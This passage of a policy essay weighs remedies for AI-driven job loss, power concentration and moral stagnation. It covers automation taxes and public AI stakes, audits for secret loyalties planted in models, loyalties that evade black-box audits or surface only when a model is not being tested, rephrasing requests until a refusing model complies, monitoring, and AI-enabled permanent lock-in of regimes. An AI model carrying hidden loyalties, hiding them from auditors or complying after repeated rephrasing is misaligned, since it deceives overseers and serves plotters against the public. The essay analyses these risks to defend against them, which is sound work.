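A tax on AI use could slow the spiral by reducing how much companies automate. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example with seven companies, a tax of 0.30 on each automated task would make each company bear the full cost of the demand it removes, so it would automate 35 per cent of its tasks instead of 65. A flat tax on profits would raise money but would not change how much companies automate, because the choice that earns most before the tax also earns most after it.

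In practice, a tax office can't easily identify an automated task, so politicians propose taxing things it can measure. One is tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and suppliers bill by. Rep. Greg Casar's office announced a token tax bill in August (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rate would rise with unemployment and the revenue would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. A token tax would also fall on a hospital that used AI to help its doctors without replacing any. And if unemployment rose because an AI investment boom had collapsed, the tax would go up just as the industry was failing.

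Other Democrats have proposed different taxes. Senator Mark Kelly's bill combines a tax on AI use with a 5 per cent tax on digital advertising and a 50 per cent tax on excess profits, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Senator Ruben Gallego wants a 10 per cent tax on data centres' revenue and a robot tax to pay for public works, according to *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. Alap Shah, co-author of the Citrini report, also favours taxing windfall gains from AI, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026).

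Public ownership would give people a share of profits before any tax. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested that the largest AI companies give the government 5 per cent of their shares, worth about $800 billion. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* calculates that selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise $1.4 trillion over ten years if prices rose by 10 per cent a year. That would cover a little over half the benefits for 5 million displaced workers, and the fund would then be empty. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50 per cent stake, which *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values at $7 trillion. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that his fund would pay dividends to the public and spend money on housing. If it paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, each adult could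 receive about $1,300 annually.

A fund that holds AI shares would be good insurance against displacement, because the shares would probably rise if AI replaced many workers. But it would offer little protection in an investment bust, when the shares would collapse as people lost their jobs. Norway avoids this problem by investing its oil money in thousands of companies around the world.

AI companies have also made pledges. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The company was valued at close to $1 trillion, so the stake would be worth about $50 billion, enough to give 5 million people half pay for ten weeks. Anthropic had not decided who would benefit.

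### Proposals and laws

Most of these ideas were still only proposals in late 2026:

| Measure | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Usually up to 26 weeks | Law |
| Investment accounts for children | $1,000 for each child born in 2025–2028 | Law |
| Wyden | 52 weeks of benefits in a slump | Bill |
| Casar | Token tax to fund jobs | Bill |
| Kelly | Taxes on AI use, advertising and excess profits | Bill |
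| Sanders | 50 per cent public stake in AI companies | Bill |
| Warner and Hawley | Employers report AI-related layoffs | Bill, with support from both parties |
| Gallego | Data-centre and robot taxes, public works | Political platform |
| Altman | 5 per cent public stake in AI companies | Suggestion |
| Anthropic's fund | 5 per cent of its own shares | Pledge |

Anthropic wants to extend the children's accounts to all working-age adults, but concedes that they grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. At a 5 per cent return, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 after 18 years. The United States has also reduced access to wage insurance, since Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance stop accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

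The bills had stalled by October, and most Republicans were following President Trump's hands-off approach to AI, according to a New York Times report relayed by the World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper. The Democrats have since won control of Congress. But the bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto any that replace them.

Congress acted within two weeks in 2020 because almost everyone could see the emergency. Job losses that spread from one occupation to another over five years might never look so urgent. Barak thinks the policy would be much better if governments prepared it before angry voters forced them to act. Extra effort could do the most good in this early preparation. New computer systems for benefits and automatic rules for extending them cost little compared with a slump, and they would be useful whatever caused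 it. The think tank Third Way proposes a national benefits system with such rules, along with federal wage insurance.

### When the jobs do not return

Automatic rules help only if they use the right trigger. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI leaves the economy with 6 per cent fewer workers, and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. Yet unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, because many people stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed. Starting from 4 per cent, it would reach about 6 per cent, far below the 8.5 per cent threshold in Wyden's bill. Anthropic's framework has the same weakness, since it reserves its stronger measures for unemployment of around 10 per cent, although it also advises governments to watch wages and labour force participation.

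The support displaced workers need also depends on whether job losses are permanent, so *Resilient by Design* proposes two schemes. If the losses are short-lived, workers would get longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance to help them move to other work. If the losses are large and lasting, people would get a guaranteed income, with less pressure to find a job. A government that can't yet tell which situation it faces could start the first scheme, which needs a few years of borrowing, and design the second. That would only postpone the hardest question, which is whether owners would go on paying high taxes for decades to fund a guaranteed income for people whose work they no longer need.

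Keeping people's work valuable would be easier. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want developers to build AI that makes workers more expert, and think government prizes could encourage this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for 'Pro Worker-AI' Plan In New Paper* (2026). Johnson's example is the $1 million prize that an American defence agency offered for a self-driving car in 2004. It shows that a small prize can start an industry, although that industry is now replacing drivers. Anthropic goes further and would support rules to slow displacement if it happened faster than the economy could adapt. It wants these rules to cover every company, since voluntary restraint would fail much as it does in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

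### Jobs lost in one country, profits in another

American proposals assume that the government supporting the displaced workers can also tax the companies that gained. Suppose an American bank closes a call centre in Manila and uses an AI system in Texas instead. The Philippines loses the wages and the income tax on them. The profit and the AI use are both in the United States, so even a tax on AI tokens would bring the Philippines nothing. Its central bank could cut interest rates, but investors might then move their money elsewhere and push down the currency.

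Anthropic notes that only 52 per cent of the world's people have any form of social protection, and many countries could not expand their systems quickly. Countries that sell office services abroad would need a share of the AI profits earned elsewhere. None of the American bills described here would give them one.

### What money does not replace

Recipients in the cash trial felt better during the first year, but after that their well-being was no higher than the comparison group's. Most recipients had jobs, so the trial can't show how cash would affect people who had lost theirs. It does suggest that regular payments may not make people happier for long.

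Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* argues that the decline of manufacturing showed how much purpose and identity people get from work. Public jobs like those Casar and Gallego propose might replace some of what people lose. Caring for an elderly neighbour is plainly useful, and AI may take a long time to learn to do it. But a lawyer who spent twenty years becoming an expert might still feel humiliated by taking such a job. Many pensioners live well without paid work, but they usually expected to retire, and their friends retired at about the same time.

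## What can be done about concentrated power and stagnation

A government can send money to people after they lose their jobs, but there may be nobody left who can undo a successful power grab. Safeguards against power concentration therefore have to be in place before anyone attempts one. Remedies for stagnation have no such deadline and are much less developed.

### Finding hidden loyalties

An audit for hidden loyalties could stop someone from getting a government or army to adopt a model that secretly serves that person. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the hypothetical example of a model that overlooks intelligence incriminating the person it serves.

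Auditors do much better when they can see inside the model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

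Researchers disagree about how much auditors can learn from questions alone. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says that such "black-box" audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. But in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train loyalties that evade black-box audits into openly available models. A lot depends on how often the loyalty shows. Suppose auditors ask 10,000 random questions. If the loyalty affects one answer in 1,000, they will almost certainly see it. If it affects one answer in a million, the chance that they see it even once is:

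> 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1 per cent

A loyalty that a model acts on so rarely is also less useful to a plotter, who must foresee the exact situation in which the model should act. A model that used its own judgement to help the plotter every day could do far more harm, but auditors would have many more chances to notice the loyalty, unless the model could tell when they were testing it.

A model can also favour someone without being told to. Kwon and colleagues mention a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which displayed its searches, so users noticed in July 2025 that it was looking up Elon Musk's posts. xAI said the model had tried to work out what its maker thought. If so, nobody had intended the bias, and it wasn't a secret loyalty as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*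 defines the term. A ministry using the model would still have received slanted advice.

Better security inside AI companies would make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. Forethought suggests that companies may need to record all their training data and keep some audit details from their own staff, so that an insider can't practise evading the audits.

### What the law covers and what companies have promised

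In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The law, SB 315, covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 and publish a redacted version of the report. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger fine is at most 0.6 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

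SB 315 addresses dangers other than power concentration. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped someone build a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An executive who used a model loyal to them to gain control of a government without bloodshed would probably cause no such incident. The auditors check whether the company complies with the law, so a company could pass its audit while its model secretly served the chief executive.

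Parts of the law would still help. Developers must explain how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised changes, which would hinder a rogue engineer but not an executive authorised to approve the change. The law also bars companies from punishing covered employees who report violations, but revealing a plan to give the president a specially obedient model might not count as reporting a violation of this law.

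Rules on developers' internal use of their models could expose a secret lead, but they are similarly narrow. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California defines catastrophic risk as Illinois does, so a company need not reveal how far ahead its internal models are or who commands them.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). In September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies promise technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive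 the reports.

The accord's outside audits could start sooner than those in Illinois, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The controls focus on cyber, biological and chemical threats and on models that break into other systems. Companies have only promised to follow the accord, so dismissing an auditor would not break the law.

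Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These requirements would give outsiders some warning of an intelligence explosion, the most likely way for one developer to get far ahead of the others.

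### Limits on government use of AI

An audit can't stop a model from openly obeying the person entitled to command it. If that person is a president who wants to punish opponents, the safeguard has to be a limit on what the government may do. A law could forbid mass surveillance of citizens, require a human decision before an AI weapon kills, or ban military systems that a single official controls.

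In the United States, some of these limits are only policy, which a government can usually change without asking Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation says current policy keeps a human in the loop in military uses of AI, but that officials delegate more as the systems get faster and more reliable. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to write limits into the annual defence bill. The House had passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

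Even a clear law may not restrain a government that ignores it. War on the Rocks argues that Congress cannot legally force a disobedient executive to comply, so it has to withhold money, investigate or impeach instead. These methods may be too slow to restrain an automated agency.

Some researchers therefore want to train AI systems to follow the law. An AI tax inspector, for example, would refuse an order to audit people for their politics, whoever gave it. This could restore some of the protection that reluctant officials provide today. But somebody has to decide what the law requires in a disputed case, and if the president's own lawyers decide, the system would offer no more protection than a loyal official.

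### Model character or human oversight

Anthropic relies partly on its models' character. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it hopes to instil, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak praises the intention but thinks oversight matters more. He is glad that Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance, yet he doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself when to leak secrets, and he considers it undemocratic for a company to build one. Anthropic largely agrees, since its constitution tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Barak and Anthropic still disagree about how much protection refusals can give.

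Refusals by a model are weaker than refusals by people, because a plotter can keep asking. When a thousand officials receive an unlawful order, one honest person may be enough to expose it. When a plotter rephrases a request to a model, one compliant answer may be enough to carry it out. If a model refuses 99 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 100 attempts is:

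> 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

Refusals are much more useful if someone is monitoring the attempts. A monitor with a 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt has a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of catching at least one of 100 attempts. Character and oversight therefore strengthen each other, provided the monitor reports to someone other than the plotter. Oversight also covers specially trained models that never refuse. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general models and may not fully fit specialised ones.

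Barak thinks the traits that make AI a poor moral hero could make it an excellent monitor. It could read secret files that no human inspector may see, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. Officials also can't overwhelm it with documents. If a ministry sent a legislative committee 2 million pages, ten staff members who each read 300 pages a day would need almost two years. An AI system could search the pages in a day or so and tell the staff which ones to read.

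Courts, legislatures and newspapers can buy the models that AI companies sell to the public, but they have no special right to the strongest ones or to the government's files. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give federal agencies a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Testing before release is sensible, but it lets the executive branch see a new model before the judges and legislators who should check that branch's work.

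### Competition policy

Competition policy could prevent one company from controlling the systems everyone else depends on. In Hadshar's story, blocking the merger would have left citizens with AI advisers from an independent rival. 80,000 Hours also suggests writing contracts between AI companies and governments so that neither side gains too much influence, and building data centres in democracies other than the United States.

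American courts have had the power to break up monopolies since 1890, so using this safeguard requires no new law. But a competition case can take years, and judges usually ask whether a merger would raise prices or reduce choice, not whether it would threaten democracy. Competition also gives developers a reason to neglect safety. Agreements among rivals can weaken that incentive, and the companies that signed the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Competition authorities would have to make sure that the companies don't also agree on whom to supply.

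### Safeguards that the powerful can remove

As 80,000 Hours admits, the main difficulty with all these measures is that people in authority may remove them once they become inconvenient. The table shows who could do so.

| Safeguard | What it could stop | Status in late 2026 | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | A model that secretly serves one person | Voluntary | The developer |
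| Disclosure of internal use | A secret lead over everyone else | Narrow state law | The state, or Congress by overriding it |
| Limits on government AI | Automated repression | Partly policy | The executive, where no law exists |
| Strong AI for courts, legislatures and the press | An executive too fast to check | No special right of access | Developers or the government, by restricting access |
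| Models that refuse | An obedient AI workforce | Company practice | The developer, or a customer with its own version |
| Competition policy | Control by one company | Law | Regulators who decline to act |

Governments and companies have already put pressure on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force solely to challenge them. Colorado then replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado's original act dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, but a state law against power grabs could face the same pressure.

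A federal law could remove or strengthen state safeguards. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws. Another proposal would override state rules for three years, which Utah legislator Doug Fiefia calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Technology companies reply that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms. A federal minimum that allowed stricter state laws would prevent anyone from abolishing every safeguard with one decision.

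80,000 Hours concludes that nobody yet knows how tractable power concentration is, because so few people have tried to prevent it. It is optimistic about audits and information security, and it points out that almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if a tiny group took control. But the economic forces behind the danger may be too strong to change, and people may not notice in time.

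The available measures work best against less powerful plotters. An engineer or foreign spy who wanted to build a secret loyalty into an AI system would have to get past company security and auditors, while a head of government could replace the auditors. Extra effort could therefore do a lot to prevent secret loyalties, but much less to stop an elected leader who already controls the ministries and the army.

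Badly planned work on power concentration could increase the danger. Detailed descriptions of how to seize power could give someone ideas, and a leader who thought rivals were preparing to seize power might act first. Stronger government control over AI companies would make a corporate takeover harder but a political one easier. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It prefers measures that would be of little use to someone trying to seize power, such as transparency.

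### Training models on more than one outlook

Stagnation is a different problem, because a model can follow every law and still leave all its users with the same opinions. Developers could respond with pluralistic training, which teaches a model to represent several moral outlooks. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three versions. A model could describe the range of reasonable answers, adopt the outlook the user chooses, or give each answer as often as people in a given population would.

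None of these guarantees moral progress. A model that matched British opinion in 1750 would seldom have mentioned abolishing slavery, and one that described only "reasonable" views might have left abolition out. Letting users choose an outlook helps only if they try outlooks other than their own. To prevent stagnation, a model would also have to offer the best arguments for some unpopular positions, and its developers would have to decide which of thousands to include.

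Developers could share that decision with the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. That model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules and showed less social bias. The experiment shows that public input is practical, but a majority vote can preserve the majority's blind spots. Several models with different rules would protect better against shared errors than one model with the most popular rules.

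### The Habermas Machine and other aids to reasoning

AI could also help people argue with one another. Google DeepMind named its "Habermas Machine" after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who believed that free and equal discussion can produce agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

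Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose one. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to improve it.

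In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each group also wrote statements as a human mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and rated its statements clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average after the discussion. The final statements reflected minority objections as well as the majority's view. The researchers found similar results in an online assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

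These results are encouraging for a cheap tool, but 56 per cent is only slightly better than an even split, and the human mediators had no professional training. The machine also doesn't check facts. Most importantly, the experiments measured agreement, and people can agree on something unjust. Eighteenth-century planters, for example, might have used the machine to settle on a humane-sounding defence of slavery. The machine would be more useful for moral progress if the group included those affected by its decision, but animals and future generations can't take part.

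More recent trials tested moral advice to individuals. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column, and found that Americans rated the model's advice slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct. But people can admire advice without learning from it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closer to showing a moral benefit, because critical replies left people more willing to repair a quarrel than flattering ones did. However, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the study with the "immoral" chatbot, reports that a chatbot can shift people's values, so a tool that can improve those values can probably also corrupt them.

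### Practising judgement

There is better evidence that teaching can change moral behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 American students to a class on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Both groups read an article and discussed it for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Campus receipts showed that the share of larger food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat, but stayed at 52 per cent in the other group.

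Receipts are much stronger evidence than questionnaire answers, but these covered only 495 students. The experiment can't show which part of the class made the difference, but it does show that an hour or two of ordinary teaching can affect what people do, at least for a while.

People who use AI at work could also keep practising without it. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automated controls could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. A court could ask judges to write down a provisional sentence before seeing the AI system's recommendation. This would take more time, and some defendants might get worse sentences if the system were better than the judges. But the court would keep judges who could tell when the system was wrong.

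### Keeping decisions reversible

A society that may be morally mistaken should avoid decisions it can't undo. Legislators can give a law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. The US Congress did this with 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, but the expanded power to demand business records lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to reconsider a law, but they can still renew it without doing so. A government could likewise approve an AI system for use in courts or schools for five years at a time, and keep enough trained staff to do without it.

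Expiry dates on laws can guard against stagnation, but safeguards against power concentration should be hard to remove. If a ban on AI surveillance had an expiry date, a would-be autocrat could wait for it to lapse. The best compromise is to entrench the means of correcting mistakes, such as elections, independent courts and free speech, while leaving most other policies open to change. Some other protections, including the ban on slavery, should also be permanent, but each addition increases the risk of entrenching an error.

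### Paternalism and the measurement of success

Critics can fairly ask what right developers or officials have to improve everyone else's morals. Many people use a chatbot to write an email or hear a kind word, not to have their beliefs examined. A government that required chatbots to challenge its citizens' values would also gain a powerful means of controlling opinion.

The charge is strong against compulsory moral guidance but much weaker against optional tools. Developers also cannot avoid influencing users, since even a model that flatters them affects their judgement. A reasonable rule would let adults choose how much challenge they want in private matters, where they may prefer comfort to criticism, but expect more of people who decide for others. For example, a judge who relies on AI without being able to assess it puts defendants at risk.

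Success is hard to measure for the same reason. A vegetarian would count the fall in students' meat purchases as progress, while a cattle farmer would not. One way round this is to measure how well people tell good arguments from bad ones. These figures are invented:

| | Persuaded by a sound argument | Persuaded by a flawed one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| AI that helps people reason | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
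| AI that persuades | 40% | 38% | 2 points |

The persuasive AI changes the most minds but leaves people slightly worse at judging arguments. Researchers could repeat the test months later without AI to see whether people had learned anything. The test would work for arguments with false facts or faulty logic, because people with different outlooks can agree on those flaws. It would not settle whether animals matter as much as people, and a society could do well on it for decades without correcting its worst mistake.

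### Control or distribution

The main conflict between remedies is whether to restrict strong AI or spread it, which Barak describes as a conflict between control and distribution. Control includes limiting access to models and to information about AI research, and distribution includes making the use of AI more transparent.

Anthropic faced this choice with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. It restricted access to a small group of trusted partners, then added another 150 organisations in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Software makers could use the delay before a wider release to repair weaknesses before criminals found them. But the partners Fortune mentions are big technology companies and banks, not courts or newspapers.

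How widely to spread access to AI depends on the danger. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, since it can find and repair faults cheaply, so he favours spreading access. He is less sure about biological weapons. Suppose one user in 10 million tries to build such a weapon each year. A model with 500 vetted users would almost never have such a user, while a model with 500 million users would have about 50. If refusals and monitoring stopped 99 per cent of them, one would still succeed every two years on average, which is far too often for a weapon that could kill millions.

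Developers can refuse help with biological weapons and still release the rest of a model's abilities, so a newspaper could still use the model to analyse government contracts. This is why Barak wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Where an ability can't safely go to everyone, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing it with several independent bodies, including Congress and auditors, so that no single group has it alone.

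Monitoring makes wide access to AI safer, but it threatens privacy. Barak argues that the risk of exposure may deter a foreign agent who would have little to lose if the AI could only refuse. He proposes that AI monitors read conversations under strict rules about what they may report, with no human access and limits on how long the data is kept. The rules would need outside enforcement, since a government that could rewrite them could use the monitors to search for dissidents instead of terrorists.

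Pausing AI development raises the same conflict. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but inspectors would need intrusive powers to enforce it, and today's leading companies might keep their lead. Barak compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which favoured countries that already had the bomb. He still thinks governments should consider a pause if they can verify it. He notes that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a detailed plan from the AI Futures Project, combines a pause with open research and wide access to AI.

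### Measures that help against more than one harm

Some measures avoid these conflicts. Auditing a model for hidden aims can find a loyalty someone planted or a goal the model developed in training, so it reduces the risks of both a coup and an AI takeover. 80,000 Hours also recommends AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. Voters could use them to recognise a power grab and examine their own moral beliefs, as long as the tools didn't all come from one supplier. Spreading the economic gains widely would support people who lose their jobs and leave them with money to organise, sue or fund a newspaper.

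Better public records would also help and would cost little. Democrats in the next Congress plan to examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress could also require each agency to publish a yearly count of the jobs and decisions it has handed to AI. Economists could use the figures to track job displacement, and judges and journalists could see where the government no longer needs people who might refuse an order. The figures would also show which officials were losing practice at making hard decisions.

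## How the ranking depends on permanence, time horizon and values

Better public records would help against all three harms. Once a funder has paid for those records, the choice of what to support next depends heavily on how long each harm would last and whether anyone could undo it.

### Recovery from a slump

The United States recovered from the worst slump in its history. Between 1929 and 1933 output fell by 29 per cent, unemployment reached 25 per cent and nearly a third of banks failed, according to the St. Louis Fed's *How Bad Was the Great Depression*. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing on the lessons of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's recovery programme, said that unemployment was down to 12 per cent by 1940 and that, by one estimate, output had grown by 65 per cent since 1933. Compared with 1929, output in 1940 was therefore:

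> 0.71 × 1.65 ≈ 1.17

The economy was producing about 17 per cent more than before the crash, but recovery had been slow and unemployment was still high. A second downturn began in 1937 and pushed unemployment back up to 19 per cent. According to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the 19 recessions in the 75 years before the Depression lasted less than two years on average, while the Depression lasted more than a decade. Better policy might have shortened it. Romer (2009), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Senate that Roosevelt's emergency spending broke with the past but was small relative to the problem.

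Ten years is thus a reasonable guess for how long a severe slump would last if governments handled it badly. But that guess depends on employers needing the workers again, as they did in the 1940s. If AI permanently lowered the value of human work, as in Restrepo's model, the loss could last much longer than any depression.

A slump can also have political effects that outlast it. The Nazi Party's share of the German vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, when millions of Germans were out of work. Historians disagree about how much the slump contributed to Hitler's rise, but economic recovery could not undo the murders his regime committed.

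### How long dictatorships last

Most dictatorships end within a few decades. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, examined 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Leaders held power for about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long, because many survived the fall of a leader. Military regimes had about a 13 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year, and monarchies about 2 per cent. Regimes born in revolutions last longer, nearly 40 years on average compared with 15 for other authoritarian governments, according to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020).

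If the yearly risk of collapse stays the same, a regime's expected lifespan is one divided by that risk:

> military regime: 1 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 8 years
>
> monarchy: 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years

For an expected lifespan of 200 years, the risk would have to be 0.5 per cent a year, a quarter of the figure for monarchies.

The end of a regime doesn't necessarily free the people who lived under it. More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979. Countries that were recently democratic have better prospects. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, finds that democracy returned after 54 per cent of the democratic breakdowns of the past 30 years.

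*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes of every kind since 1789. Djuve and colleagues write that "all political regimes eventually die." They define regime change more broadly than Geddes and colleagues do, which makes regimes look shorter-lived. For example, Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

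They also find that regimes are more likely to break down when the country is poor or its economy is growing slowly or shrinking, and that coups are the most common way regimes end. An autocrat with an automated army and a booming AI economy would be much safer from both dangers. The record is therefore good evidence about how long an AI-assisted autocrat would last while still depending on human soldiers, but poor evidence about one who didn't depend on them.

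### How long moral errors last

Moral errors can last far longer than the regimes that enforce them. Hammurabi's laws regulated slavery in Babylon in about 1750 BCE, and Mauritania became the last country to abolish it in law in 1981, some 3,700 years later. England punished sex between men from 1533 until 1967, through a civil war and several changes of dynasty. Societies can also correct an error and then return to it. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France did not abolish it again until 1848.

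None of these errors needed advanced technology to last, so a thousand years of moral stagnation is less far-fetched than a two-hundred-year dictatorship. But AI would be responsible only for the extra delay. If people would take 300 years to recognise a wrong without AI and 400 years with it, AI would have added 100 years. This extra delay is almost impossible to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI.

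### Why AI could make rulers and values last longer

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Such an institution would have to remember its values, keep acting on them and defeat anyone who tried to stop it.

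Founders have always had trouble making themselves understood after their deaths. They can leave a written constitution, but later judges have to guess what it means in cases the founders never imagined. An AGI could store the founders' views in much greater detail and answer questions about new cases. Computers can also protect stored information from decay by keeping several copies and going with the majority. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of recording a particular 0 or 1 wrongly. The chance that at least two are wrong is:

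> 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent

With five copies, the chance that most of them are wrong falls to about 0.001 per cent. The copies would have to be in different places, since one fire or meteorite could otherwise destroy them all.

An AI system can store a record of an institution's values more easily than it can keep acting on them, because its goals might gradually change as it keeps learning. For important decisions, the institution could therefore restart an untouched copy of the original system, tell it what had happened since and ask for its judgement. The institution could also forbid any line of thought that might change its values, which in the extreme would mean halting progress in philosophy. A regime that did this would impose moral stagnation to keep its power.

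Finnveden and colleagues then consider the usual reasons regimes collapse. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but foreign armies destroyed it after 12 years. A world government with an automated army would not face invasion or a coup. If society had already discovered every important technology, no new invention could upset the balance of power.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes ways values could become permanent without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, not because the older ones change their minds. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work this way too. If so, it could stop once people can choose the values of their children and of the AI systems that do most of the work, since each generation might then pass on its own mistakes. People might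 also alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party, perhaps because friends expected it as a sign of loyalty.

Rulers could hold power indefinitely without having perfect control from the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government that can hold power for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling in its first year. If the yearly risk never changes, its chance of lasting 200 years is 0.98^200, or about 2 per cent. If the regime halves the yearly risk every decade, its chance of never falling is about 67 per cent. Most of the danger to such a regime comes in its first 20 years, so opponents would have their best chance then.

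### Doubts about lock-in

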